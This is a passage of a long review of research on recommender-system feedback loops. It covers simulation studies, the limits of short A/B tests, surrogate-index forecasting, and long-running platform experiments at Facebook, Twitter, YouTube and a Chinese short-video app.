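The largest collective effect came from SpectralCF, an algorithm that detects broad patterns in the whole network of users and items. On the Amazon data, its collective Gini coefficient rose from 0.71 with no acceptance to 0.95 with full acceptance. Coffee, the top seller, had 36% more purchases at 80% acceptance than at 20%, while electrical outlets had 86% fewer.

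The central result concerns individual variety, which rises with acceptance in the left-hand column but falls in the right-hand column under every algorithm and at every acceptance rate. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the gain is illusory. In their account, following recommendations gives people a more varied start, but the feedback loop then narrows their choices.

But the acceptance rates include zero, at which nobody follows any recommendation, so the recommender cannot be causing a decline that also happens at that rate. The rule for independent choices may be causing it, because it makes people whose past choices were uneven more likely to choose popular items, which can make their later choices even more uneven. The Gini coefficient also tends to rise as a person's history gets longer. Someone who buys coffee and one new thing every month has a coefficient of 0.36 after six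 months and 0.47 after thirty, even though their habit hasn't changed.

Isolating the recommender's effect requires comparing runs with and without it on the same date. In that comparison, individual variety rises or stays about the same. The rise may mean little, because the Gini coefficient ignores how many different items someone chooses. A listener who plays two artists ten times each scores 0, the most even score possible, while one who plays a favourite sixteen times and four others once each scores 0.6. According to Barlacchi and colleagues, Last.fm listeners under SpectralCF mostly spread their plays more evenly over music they already knew. The result for the concentration of Amazon purchases is more robust, because concentration is higher with the recommender than without it on the same date and also grows over time.

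### The choice of algorithm

The same group had already run a similar simulation on Amazon purchases, with 2,191 customers and seven algorithms. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025), moving from no acceptance to full acceptance raised the similarity between users by 110% under LightGCN and lowered it by 33% under NeuMF. At full acceptance, LightGCN recommended only the twenty most popular kinds of product. NeuMF was also the most accurate of the seven, so a shop choosing between these algorithms could have kept its customers' purchases different without giving up accuracy. In this simulation, too, individual variety was greater at higher acceptance rates. The gain came from medium and heavy buyers, while variety hardly changed for the lightest tenth.

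However, the same algorithm can have different effects in different simulations. SpectralCF made customers only moderately more alike in the 2025 simulation but had one of the strongest effects in the 2026 one, although both used purchases from the same collection. In the 2026 accuracy tests, run before the loop began, the three algorithms that later made Amazon customers most alike recommended only 2 to 7% of the products, while the other five recommended at least 39%. That share can depend on how researchers tune and test an algorithm as well as on its design, which may explain why SpectralCF's effect differed between the simulations.

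*On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems* (Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, 2026) tests eight algorithms and a plain bestseller list over about 50 rounds on four datasets. Recommendations became more concentrated in every case except NeuMF on the smallest dataset. The simulated users picked at random from a list of 30 items, so the result can't be due to them preferring popular items. The algorithms produced the concentration from the initial data and their own earlier lists.

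Holzleitner and colleagues also tested two corrections. One makes room in each list for less popular items, and the other matches the list's mix of popular and obscure items to the mix in the user's history. On a large set of film ratings, both reduced the bias towards popular items throughout the simulation, provided the researchers gave them a high weight. On sparser product ratings, they sometimes had little effect.

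### When a language model describes the users

Some recommenders now use large language models to write user profiles, generate extra training data or choose the recommendations. *EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) tracked the errors of such systems through five rounds of retraining. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-4o inferred the age, gender and occupation of 5,400 people from the films they had rated. Compared with the records, it got the occupation wrong for 93%, the age for 74% and the gender for 25%. It labelled many people film critics, an occupation that does not appear in the records. When the researchers repeated the request, the inferred age changed for 21% of users. Occupation is hard for people to infer from a list of films too, but the recommender trains on the guess as if it were a fact about the user.

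Repeated retraining did not correct these errors, but it hardly increased them. The error rate for occupation stayed above 93% and the rate of inconsistent ages stayed around 21%, while the share of people labelled male rose from 85.9% to 86.8%. However, the systems' bias towards popular items grew with retraining.

In another system that Park and colleagues tested, the language model itself chose the recommendations, and 4% of the films and 13% of the local businesses it recommended did not exist. Over five rounds, the distance between two groups of users in the system's internal representation grew from 3.7 to 9.3, whereas LightGCN showed little or no such trend. The two groups had watched nearly the same mix of genres, so a difference in taste does not seem to explain the split. Park and colleagues defined the groups by their final positions, which makes a growing distance easier to find,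 though they treated LightGCN the same way. The model choosing the items was OPT-6.7B, a small model from 2022, so its rate of invented items is weak evidence about current systems. The skewed profiles and invented occupations did reappear when the researchers used two newer models to write the profiles.

By default, every new record in this simulation was a recommendation that the user was assumed to have accepted. When Park and colleagues took half of the new records from what people had actually consumed, the biases weakened but remained. On the film data, recall (the share of people's actual choices that the system finds) rose by 24% over the five rounds instead of falling by 6%. In a similar theoretical result, *LLM Biases* (2026) finds that the long-run diversity of recommendations depends on how much of the training data reflects users' own preferences and how much comes from AI agents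 acting for them.

Language models can also simulate the users. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave up to 20,000 artificial shoppers personalities based on real purchase histories. In each of 15 rounds, a language model picked one item for each shopper. The study compared ordinary recommenders with generative ones, which produce an item as a sequence of codes instead of scoring every candidate. The generative recommenders generally narrowed shoppers' exposure less, and larger models kept more niche products in circulation. Codes based on who had bought what led to more narrowing than codes based on the meaning of the items. Yang and colleagues measured the range of products shown, whereas Park and colleagues tested different systems and measured the distance between groups of users, so their results don't contradict each other.

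### Sufficient mechanisms and unknown sizes

Winecoff and colleagues compare such simulations to Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which a simple preference about one's neighbours is enough to divide a town. The model does not measure how much of any real town's segregation that preference explains. Chaney and colleagues likewise showed that retraining can make people's choices more alike even if their tastes never change. In later simulations, the outcome depended on the algorithm, the acceptance rate and the starting records. For example, *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a simulation in which one algorithm made sales more diverse for Kindle books but not for games.

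The size of the simulated effect depends on numbers that the researchers chose. In *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021), giving the simulated users a stronger preference for popular films shifted their viewing toward more popular films over time, even though the recommender stayed the same. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026) warns that small errors in the rule for users' responses may compound over many rounds. If an interest grows by 1% a round but the simulation assumes 2%, the predicted rise after 24 rounds is 61% instead of 27%.

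Several of the disagreements come from such rules. Jiang and colleagues' model assumes that clicking on an item typically raises a user's interest in it, which builds in the narrowing of individuals' interests. Chaney and colleagues hold tastes fixed, so only behaviour can converge. In Barlacchi and colleagues' model, users spread their accepted choices over a list of 20, which may partly explain why following recommendations makes their consumption more even. In *T-RECS*, Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021) surveyed 15 simulation studies and found that simulations of filter bubbles also differ in how they define one. They built a shared software package partly so that researchers could change one assumption at a time.

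The simulated users in these retraining studies also never quarrel, leave the platform or post anything themselves, and the catalogue usually stays fixed. The simulations are therefore much more informative about which products sell than about trust between neighbours. A randomised experiment at an online retailer (Lee and Hosanagar, 2018, cited in Barlacchi et al., 2025) provides some outside evidence on the direction of the effect on sales. It found that recommendations widened the range of products individual customers bought but reduced the overall diversity of sales.

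## What a short experiment can and cannot measure

Simulations can show that a mechanism works, but not how large its effect is on a real platform. A platform can measure that effect directly by showing a new ranking to a random group of users and comparing them with a group that still has the old one. Drawing on a workshop of 26 experts, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating for the Long Term* that platforms with over 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year. Many are launch experiments, which help companies decide whether to release a change. Most last two weeks or less, while harm to a community may take years to develop.

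### From ranking weights to company goals

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four possible meanings of "platforms maximize X".

| Level | Typical measures | Time span |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking weights | Predicted clicks, predicted quality of a post | One viewing |
| Launch metrics | Differences in clicks, views and quality between test groups | 1–2 weeks |
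| Holdout metrics | Differences in views, daily users and quality between users with and without a team's changes | Typically 6–12 months |
| Company-level goals | Total daily users, revenue, share of views going to rule-breaking posts | Quarters and years |

A holdout is a random group of users from whom the company withholds a change for months or years to measure its long-run effect.

Slow harm can go undetected at all four levels. Suppose a company releases 100 ranking changes in a year, and each raises hostility between two ethnic groups by 0.001 standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average). The ranking weights concern single posts, so they do not measure hostility. A launch experiment would need survey answers from about 15.7 million people in each of its treatment and control groups to detect one of these changes. By the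 end of the year the changes add up to 0.1 standard deviations, which a holdout survey of about 1,600 people per group could detect. But teams usually set holdout goals in views, daily users and quality scores, so the survey would detect the harm only if someone thought to ask about hostility. The company-level figures cover everybody for years, but they have no comparison group, so if hostility eventually drove people away, managers could not easily tell its effect from that of a new competitor.

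### What everyone else is shown

A launch experiment estimates the average outcome for users with the new ranking minus the average for users with the old one, at a time when both rankings are in use. Anyone who wants to know what a release would do to a society needs a different quantity, which Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, call the global treatment effect:

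GTE = average outcome if everyone has the new ranking − average outcome if everyone has the old one

The effect measured in a test differs from the effect of a full release when one person's ranking affects another person's outcome, which statisticians call interference. Suppose a new ranking raises a user's hostility by *a* through the posts they see themselves, and by a further *b* if all their friends have the new ranking too. In a test on 1% of users, about 1% of each user's friends have the new ranking in both groups, so the friends' influence cancels out when the groups are compared. The test measures *a*, while a full release produces *a* + *b*. If *a* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.03, the test measures a quarter of the full effect.

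*What Can We Learn from the First Studies...* (Iyer and Schroeder, 2023) raises this problem about experiments that changed the feeds of individual Facebook and Instagram users for three months. Social media still influenced the participants' friends and relatives, as well as politicians and news media. Interference can also make a test exaggerate an effect, for example when a promoted post gains views at the expense of other posts.

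Users who have never met can interfere with each other through the training data, because platforms often train both the old and the new model on the pooled responses of both groups. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, a 2023 paper, gives the example of a new ranking that puts more weight on viewing time and so recommends more long videos. Both models then learn from a mixture that doesn't match the behaviour of either group.

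Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, looked for this effect in a large live recommender. The system had promoted recently published content in a quarter of countries. Engagement with recent content also rose in those other countries whose users had previously engaged with much the same items as users in the countries with the promotion. Brennan and colleagues do not present this correlation as rigorous proof, but it fits the idea that what the system learned in one country changed its recommendations in another.

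Pooled data can even make the worse algorithm win. Li and colleagues prove this for simple learning algorithms. An algorithm that does badly because it experiments too little can win when it shares data with a better one, since it learns from the other's experiments without bearing the losses they cause. One that does badly because it experiments too much still loses. In the imaginary town's feed, notices of local jobs never appeared because nobody had been given a chance to click on one. If engineers tested that system against one that shows some posts at random, and trained both on all the clicks, the job notices would turn up in both feeds. The narrow system would look good in the test, but after a full release it would no longer have the other system's data to learn from.

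Engineers can train each model only on its own group's data, but each model then has less to learn from, which introduces another bias. They can also assign whole countries or communities to one ranking, but this gives less precise estimates. Li and colleagues propose a check that takes fewer resources: gradually move users to the ranking that appears better and see whether overall results get worse.

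### Producers who notice only a full release

Suppose a new ranking halves the views of council news among 1% of readers. The local paper loses half a percent of its views on those stories and keeps covering the council. When the platform releases the ranking to everyone, the paper loses half its views on those stories and may take its reporter off the council. The launch experiment could not have measured this loss of coverage, because the paper had not yet reacted. Comparing against a holdout group that keeps the old ranking would not measure it either, because that group has the same reduced supply of stories.

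Cunningham and colleagues note this limit in the long-running tests of chronological feeds at several platforms, which measured effects on viewers but not on producers or on viewers' friends. A platform can randomise producers instead. *Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling* (Lada, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a test in which Facebook showed the posts of a random 2% of producers to more of their followers. These producers received 26% more likes and posted 0.19% more, which is a small average response, though responses differed between producers. The test also changed how much attention producers got, whereas the local paper is reacting to a change in which stories get attention.

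### Detecting a small shift

How many people does a test need? For a simple comparison of two equal groups, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of d standard deviations, the number per group is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Detecting a difference of 0.03 standard deviations takes about 17,400 people per group, and detecting a difference of 0.01 takes about 157,000. On a 0-to-100 scale of warmth towards a rival group, with a standard deviation of 25 points, a difference of 0.03 is three-quarters of a point. Platforms log everyone's clicks, so these sample sizes are no obstacle to measuring clicks. Measuring attitudes requires a survey, and if 2% of users answer it, the company has to invite about 870,000 people per group to detect a difference of 0.03.

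Surveying the same people before the test reduces the number of people needed. Much of the variation in their answers comes from differences that existed beforehand, and researchers can subtract the part that the earlier answers predict. If r is the correlation between answers before and after, the required number falls to (1 − r²) times the original. With r = 0.8, it drops from 17,400 to about 6,300, and from 157,000 to about 56,500.

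Assigning whole towns to a ranking can reduce interference, but it makes small effects harder to detect because people in the same town tend to resemble each other. If researchers survey 1,000 people per town and only 1% of the variation in answers lies between towns, they need about 190 towns in each group to detect a difference of 0.03 standard deviations.

Ranking changes typically move broad outcomes such as well-being and polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. They cite a 2018 Facebook survey of 100,000 people that found no difference in general well-being between users who had a major new ranking and users kept off it for six months. If the two groups were equal in size, the survey had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.018 standard deviations, so it is good evidence against a large average effect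 within six months.

A tiny average change can still involve many people. If answers follow a bell curve and the curve shifts by 0.03 standard deviations toward hostility, then in a population of 10 million, about 17,000 more people end up more than two standard deviations above the original average, where the most hostile people are. The same average change could also come from 1% of people moving by three standard deviations while nobody else moves.

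### Building up, fading and levelling off

Suppose a six-month study finds a shift of 0.03 in hostility. The effect over the next ten years depends on whether that shift grows, persists or fades after the study ends.

| Time | Each half-year adds 0.03 | Same, but a tenth of the total fades each half-year | Effect levels off at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 1 year | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
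| 2 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 10 years | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.03 |

A shift of 0.6 standard deviations would make the average person more hostile than about 73% of people were at the start. The six-month study would have the same result in all three cases, however many people took part. Measuring again after a year would help, but the researchers would then have to tell 0.06 from 0.03, which takes roughly as many people as telling 0.03 from zero.

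Companies know something about these paths for business metrics. Participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop reported that a ranking change's effect on daily users of social media takes about a month to reach half its eventual size. If the effect approaches that size exponentially, its average over a two-week test is about 15% of the eventual effect. Other effects shrink as the novelty wears off. When Pinterest tested notification badges, the gain in daily users fell from 7% to 2.5%.

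The participants thought that effects seldom change direction. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, a launch decision made after two weeks would have matched one made after two months. Exceptions are known, particularly for changes that affect the quality of content, and in some holdouts at Facebook and YouTube the early result reversed. The Netflix figure is reassuring about decisions over two months, but it is little evidence about attitudes over ten years. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence on how effects develop is scarce, partly because companies rarely keep ordinary experiments running for long.

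A test measures only what differs between the treatment and control groups, so the effects of their years of earlier exposure to the same platform cancel out. If a feed had already affected people as much as it could, another three months of it would change nothing, and the test would show no effect. Removing the feed might not reveal the earlier effect either, because that effect could persist without it. The economist Matthew Gentzkow co-led a study of people who deactivated Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 US election. He says in an article from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, that the platforms may have contributed to polarization in the past even if using them shortly before the election had little effect.

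### Forecasting the long run

Companies that cannot wait for the long-run result try to predict it from a surrogate, a short-term measure that stands in for it. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine several. Let Y be the long-term outcome, S the short-term measures and X what was known about each person beforehand. The surrogate index is the average long-term outcome among past people with the same S and X:

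μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

Researchers use older records to build an index that predicts a long-term outcome from users' early behavior. They then calculate the index for everyone in the new experiment and compare the two groups' averages. For example, suppose that in past data each extra day of visits in a user's first week goes with a 4-percentage-point higher chance of being active six months later, and each extra comment with a 1-point higher chance. If a new ranking adds 0.05 days and 0.3 comments per user, the predicted gain is (0.05 × 4) + (0.3 × 1) = 0.5 percentage points.

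Random assignment makes the short-term comparison fair, but the forecast needs two further assumptions. The key assumption, surrogacy, is that the change affects the long-term outcome only through the short-term measures. Once S and X are known, which ranking a person had must make no difference. The other, comparability, is that S and X predict Y in the experiment just as they did in the older records. Athey and colleagues illustrate the danger with advertisements. Clicks on informative advertisements may predict purchases well, but a clickbait advertisement gets clicks from people who have no interest in the product. Similarly, if the extra comments in the example come from quarrels, while those in the old records came from chats between friends, the predicted gain could be a loss.

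A feedback loop violates surrogacy in a more basic way, because the new ranking continues to affect users after the two weeks in which S is measured. In Jiang and colleagues' linear example, slowly growing interest hardly changes a user's clicks in two weeks but makes a click almost certain after a year. An index based on the first two weeks' clicks would predict almost the same future for this user as for someone whose interest does not grow. The ranking also changes as it trains on new data, so after six months users have a different model from the one tested. A surrogate can also stop predicting the long-run outcome once a team works to raise it. One workshop participant gave the example of sending users a notification every seven days, which raises activity on day seven without making anyone more likely to stay.

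Surrogates have given accurate estimates in some studies where the long-term outcome was recorded. In a California job-training programme, an estimate from six quarters of data on employment, earnings and benefits came close to the effect over nine years. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that after the first month, effects estimated with a surrogate index were indistinguishable from those on actual revenue over 18 months. But in a 21-month advertising experiment on the music service Pandora, methods that relied on observational data often gave biased estimates, sometimes with the wrong sign. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops a version of the surrogate index method for hidden causes that affect use both now and later, such as how much free time people have.

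Athey and colleagues prove that the method's assumptions, taken together, cannot be tested with the data it uses. Checking them requires at least some long experiments, and Sigerson and colleagues report that many companies have too few. The method also cannot be used without past records that link people's short-term behaviour to the long-term outcome. Platforms have such records for daily use, but generally not for community outcomes such as trust between neighbours.

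### More use, less benefit

Even a perfect forecast of engagement would not show whether people are better off. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a well-meaning host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and the reflective self's preferences count as what the user really wants.

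The user goes through a series of items. Each is worth v on average to the reflective self while its interest lasts, and costs W in time. After each item, the reflective self remains interested with probability q. With probability p, however, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. This gives

expected items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

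expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self decides whether to visit at all, and stays away if the expected benefit is negative. With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 4/5, the results are:

| Impulsive pull, p | Items per visit | Net benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3/4 | 8 | 2 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| 6/7 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

A launch experiment that raised p from 0 to 1/2 would show 20% more engagement, while users lost 20% of the benefit. Raising q to 5/6 instead, by making content interesting for longer, would also have lengthened visits from five items to six, but the benefit would have risen to 6. The platform could not tell these two changes apart from the length of visits alone. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p varies, engagement peaks where the benefit reaches zero. Just beyond that point the user abruptly quits,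 which would puzzle a company that had seen engagement rise until then.

In the model, the platform wants its users to be happy, so greed does not cause the problem. Impulsive appeal is also not always harmful. If more tempting content is also more valuable, engagement and benefit to users can rise together for a while before they diverge. The model is theoretical, and how much real use resembles eating crisps on impulse is an empirical question.

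Retention can stay constant even as users benefit less from each visit. In the model, the reflective self decides whether to come back, but it considers only whether a visit is worth more than nothing. In the table, the user keeps returning while the benefit falls from 5 to 0, so a count of daily users would not change until the user quit. Real people may also return because their friends or customers are on the platform, even if all of them would prefer to be elsewhere.

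Optimising for retention can also favour material that harms other people. According to Cunningham, clickbait and other low-quality posts typically reduce retention, so a company that looks far enough ahead has a reason to remove them. But showing less abuse, hate speech and hyper-partisan politics often reduces retention, and surveyed users are often fairly positive about it. A longer experiment would not correct this, because people who enjoy posts abusing a minority may be quite satisfied with their feeds, and members of that minority may not be on the platform.

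## Platform experiments that ran for months or years

Some companies have kept holdouts and other experiments running for months or years. In several of them, the long-term effect had the opposite sign to the short-term effect.

An experiment's result can reverse over time if the feature being tested reduces use immediately but slowly raises it by a larger amount. Suppose a platform hides a popular kind of junk video and viewing time drops 1% at once. Users gradually come to expect better things from the feed, which eventually adds 1.5%. Half of that gain arrives in the first six weeks, and half of what remains arrives in every six weeks after that. After two weeks, viewing time is still down 0.7%, so engineers who decided then would cancel the change. Viewing time would return to its old level in the tenth week and eventually settle 0.5% above it.

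### Early results that reversed

Facebook gave a random group of users a ranking function with fewer "quality terms", the parts of the formula that lower the scores of posts such as clickbait. Employees called this group the minimal-integrity holdout, because the company used "integrity" to mean its work against harmful and deceptive content. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the biggest effects came from removing the terms for clickbait and for "ad farms", which are sites that exist mainly to show advertisements. After a month, people in the group were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users. The one-month figure comes from a 2019 internal Facebook document, and the two-year result comes from *Broken Code* (2023), a book about the company by the reporter Horwitz. Cunningham and colleagues do not say how large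 the later drop was.

This test removed protections instead of adding them, so the 0.4% gain is what Facebook initially gives up by demoting clickbait. YouTube saw a similar early loss when it lowered the scores of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group. Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube engineering executive, reported these figures. He also reported that when YouTube began ranking by watch time as well as clicks in 2012, clicks fell at first and retention later rose.

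The initial effect of Facebook's notifications test took longer to reverse. The company sent some users only the few notifications it predicted they would rate most highly in a survey, and these users began visiting less. Its data scientists suspected that more satisfied people would eventually use Facebook more, so they kept the test running for a year. According to *Analytics at Meta* (2023), a blog post that quotes the team's account, use gradually rose again, and by the end of the year people who received fewer notifications were using Facebook more than those who received the usual number. The quoted account does not give the size of the difference.

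Instagram used to send the notifications that people were most likely to click. Its engineers replaced that model with one that estimated which notifications would make a real difference to whether someone used the app. According to Meta (2022), Instagram then sent substantially fewer notifications with no decline in engagement, even at first.

Reversals like these may be rarer than the published cases suggest. The notification team wrote up its result because other data scientists could learn from it, and a company has more reason to publicise a responsible choice that succeeded than one that kept losing users. The published cases show that early results can mislead, but not how often they do. In the 200 Netflix tests mentioned earlier, which Zhang, Zhao and colleagues analysed in 2023, decisions based on two weeks of data almost always matched those based on two months.

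The reported outcomes in these tests all measure use, and none concerns users' beliefs or people outside the platform. The minimal-integrity holdout also could not show how publishers would respond if Facebook removed the quality terms for everybody. Publishers had little reason to produce more clickbait for one small group, but the feed could have deteriorated much further after a full removal.

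### Chronological feeds and feeds without advertisements

Twitter introduced a ranked timeline in 2016 but kept a random 1% of users on a chronological feed for years. Huszár and colleagues (2022) used this group to measure which political content ranking amplified. As Cunningham summarises their results, ranking tended to amplify right-wing parties somewhat more than left-wing ones, but this did not hold for individual politicians. Among American news sources, it amplified partisan outlets more than those rated as centrist.

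These results measure what appeared in people's timelines, not whether anyone's opinions changed. A tilt towards one side's parties is also different from hostility between the two sides. Politicians and news outlets were writing for a platform where most people had a ranked feed, so they might have posted different things if Twitter had no ranking.

Another analysis of the same holdout, by Bandy and Lazovich (2022), found that people with the chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the share of "marginally abusive" posts was about 8% higher in the chronological feed than in the ranked one. Together, these figures imply that people with the chronological feed saw about a third fewer such posts per day (0.62 × 1.08 = 0.67). Ranking therefore looks protective if the harm depends on the proportion of abusive posts in what people read, but harmful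 if it depends on the total number. Twitter's ranking also included measures of quality, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of ranking by engagement.

Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues' workshop that they keep similar groups, and that people with chronological feeds continue to use the service substantially less for months or years. The early and late effects here have the same sign but may differ greatly in size. In a Facebook test in 2018, time spent was 3% lower after ten days and still falling. In a test in 2020, it was 20% lower on average over three months. The two feeds were not identical, so the figures don't show a single trend over time, but a company that had only the 2018 figure would probably have underestimated the loss.

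Facebook has also withheld advertisements from the feeds of a random 0.5% of its users since 2013. The company assigns people to a group when they join, and they stay in it for as long as they keep the account. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) compared how much users with and without advertisements value Facebook. In spring 2022, they asked 53,083 users in 13 countries whether they would deactivate their accounts for a month in return for an amount between $5 and $100. A random few of those who accepted would receive a real offer, which gave people a reason to answer honestly. The estimated median price for giving up Facebook for the month was $31.95 among users without advertisements and $31.04 among those with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

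However, people who saw advertisements spent 9.4% less time on Facebook. Time therefore seems to change without a proportional change in value, as it does in Kleinberg and colleagues' model of the impulsive and reflective selves. But the survey isn't quite precise enough to settle the matter. If advertisements had reduced value in the same proportion as time, the price would have been about $3.00 lower with advertisements. The 95% confidence interval runs from $3.06 lower to $1.25 higher, so it just includes that possibility.

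The researchers measured the value of Facebook only once, nine years after the experiment began, so there is no earlier result for comparison. Their survey covered only adults who were still active on Facebook, so it missed anyone who had quit because of the advertisements. But the median respondent in each group had been a member for more than 11 years, and the two medians differed by only 11 days. The survey also excluded advertisers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that if Facebook dropped advertisements for everyone, the products on sale, their prices and the platform's content could all change. Four of the seven authors work for Meta, a fifth worked there during the research, and the other two have received unrestricted gifts from the company.

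### A reminder to go to sleep

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign against late-night use. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips, mostly under thirty seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) found in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* that the campaign raised use between 1 and 5 a.m. by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. They argue that the extra use persisted because the recommender learned from people's responses to the campaign.

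The campaign ran from 29 April to 6 May. During the late-night hours, the platform added a small bonus, b, to the reminder clips' scores for a random 10% of its users:

score = f(user, video, context) + b

The other 90% kept the ordinary score, f. The bonus stopped once a reminder appeared in someone's feed, so each person received at most one boosted clip. The platform serves a typical user about 400 videos a day. Luo and colleagues sampled 100,000 people from each group, all active on the first day. In the treatment group, 18.5% received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group.

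The table shows how much more the treatment group used the app than the control group. Its numbers for the campaign week differ slightly from the headline figures because they come from weekly rather than daily data.

| Week | Use between 1 and 5 a.m. | Total use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (campaign) | +13.8% | +2.1% |
| 1 | +6.9% | +0.9% |
| 3 | +6.0% | +1.0% |
| 6 | +4.8% | +0.9% |
| 8 | +3.6% | No clear difference |

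The effect on late-night use is statistically strong in every week. The effect on total use is much less certain after the campaign ends, and is significant at the 5% level in only three of the eight weeks.

Most people in the treatment group never received a reminder clip, so the group average understates the effect on those who did. If assignment to the group mattered only through the clips, people who received one because of the campaign used the app 93% more in the early hours of the morning that week. This is a very large response to one short clip, and Luo and colleagues take its size as a sign that something else also affected use.

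#### From one clip to a different feed

Their explanation begins with content that the system shows too rarely. Suppose a user would enjoy a feed with a lot of celebrity entertainment, but the system's estimate of this taste is too low. The system shows few such videos, so the estimate stays low, much as local job notices never appeared in the imaginary town's feed.

In Luo and colleagues' model, θ is the share of such content that would suit the user best and m₀ is the system's current estimate, which is also the share it shows. New evidence with weight ω moves the estimate to

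m = (1 − ω)m₀ + ωθ

Because revising recommendations has a downside, the platform changes them only if the estimate has moved by more than some threshold Δ, that is, if ω|θ − m₀| > Δ. Luo and colleagues call the range of smaller movements an inaction zone.

For example, a user might have θ = 0.5 while the system's estimate is 0.1, and the system changes the feed only when its estimate moves by more than a threshold of 0.1. Ordinary use provides little evidence, say ω = 0.2, which would move the estimate by only 0.08, so the feed stays the same. The campaign then adds a celebrity clip that the ordinary ranking would have left out, and the user watches it. Luo and colleagues call this forced exploration. If it raises ω to 0.5, the estimate moves by 0.2, which exceeds the threshold, and the system starts showing a share of 0.3. The quality of the match, defined as 1 − (θ − share)², rises from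 0.84 to 0.96, and in the model a better match means more viewing. The revised recommendations remain even though the bonus has ended by then.

#### Tests and rival explanations

The researchers first checked that the campaign had affected app use through the late-night feed. Among people who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. during the campaign, the two groups were equally likely to receive a reminder and used the app the same amount. Because the campaign might have affected who stayed up, they repeated the comparison with people who had not used the app at night in the week before it began. These people's total use did not change significantly. Their late-night use fell by about 2%, a borderline significant result, so the reminders may have worked as intended on a few people who seldom stayed up.

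The feed still differed after the bonus ended, as it should if retraining explains the lasting effect. Over the next eight weeks, the share of recommendations that went to games was 3.9% larger than in the control group. The share was 2.5% larger for anime and 1.3% larger for sports, but 2.4% smaller for books and 0.9% smaller for civic news. The categories that gained most tended to be those that had often appeared alongside celebrity entertainment before the experiment. Luo and colleagues argue that a passing novelty, or a message that persuaded people for a while, would not have changed the feed in this way for so long.

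Advertising is a more serious rival explanation. Famous faces might have reminded people how much they enjoy entertainment, and people might then have sought out more of it. To test this, Luo and colleagues split viewing into two parts:

videos played = videos recommended × share of recommended videos that people play

People played a larger share of the videos they were offered in almost every category, with no clear relation to celebrity content. If advertising were the cause, the increase should have been largest in categories close to celebrity entertainment. Luo and colleagues infer that the system had become better at choosing individual videos within each category. They concede that the clips might have made people like the platform more overall, but viewing of live broadcasts, which a separate system handles, did not increase.

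The model also predicts the largest changes for people whose taste for celebrities the system has partly detected. The estimated effects were largest for people who had been receiving a moderate amount of celebrity content, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence for the model.

Some of the evidence does not fit this explanation well. Celebrity entertainment, the category the system had supposedly undersupplied, gained 1.5% in share during the campaign but only 0.6% over the following eight weeks, much less than games or anime. The change in the feed could also have a simpler cause. The platform's scores depend partly on the time of day, so people who had started staying up later would receive more of whatever it recommends at night. A new habit of late viewing could therefore explain both the lasting use and part of the change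 in content, even if the system had not revised its estimate of anyone's tastes. Luo and colleagues dismiss habit because it would repeat people's earlier viewing patterns, but a habit that began during the campaign would not necessarily do so.

Comparing recommendations made at the same hour would help distinguish the two explanations. A more direct test would exclude the campaign responses of half the treatment group from the training data. The researchers could not observe the system's estimates of users' tastes, so retraining is a well-supported inference from the feeds.

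#### Spillovers between the groups

The platform trains its models on pooled data, so the control group's recommendations may have changed too. Clips and related videos that became popular in the treatment group could also have risen in everyone's ranking. Luo and colleagues argue that this interference was small because only a tenth of users were in the treatment group, the campaign changed about 0.25% of those users' daily recommendations, and the system relies mainly on each user's own history. Any interference would probably have made the two groups more alike, in which case the measured effects are lower bounds.

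#### A correction of what?

In Luo and colleagues' interpretation, the system's estimate of what some users liked was wrong, and the campaign supplied the evidence needed to improve its recommendations. They suggest that platforms could design other campaigns to discover hidden tastes, but acknowledge that this conflicts with the original purpose of reducing unhealthy use.

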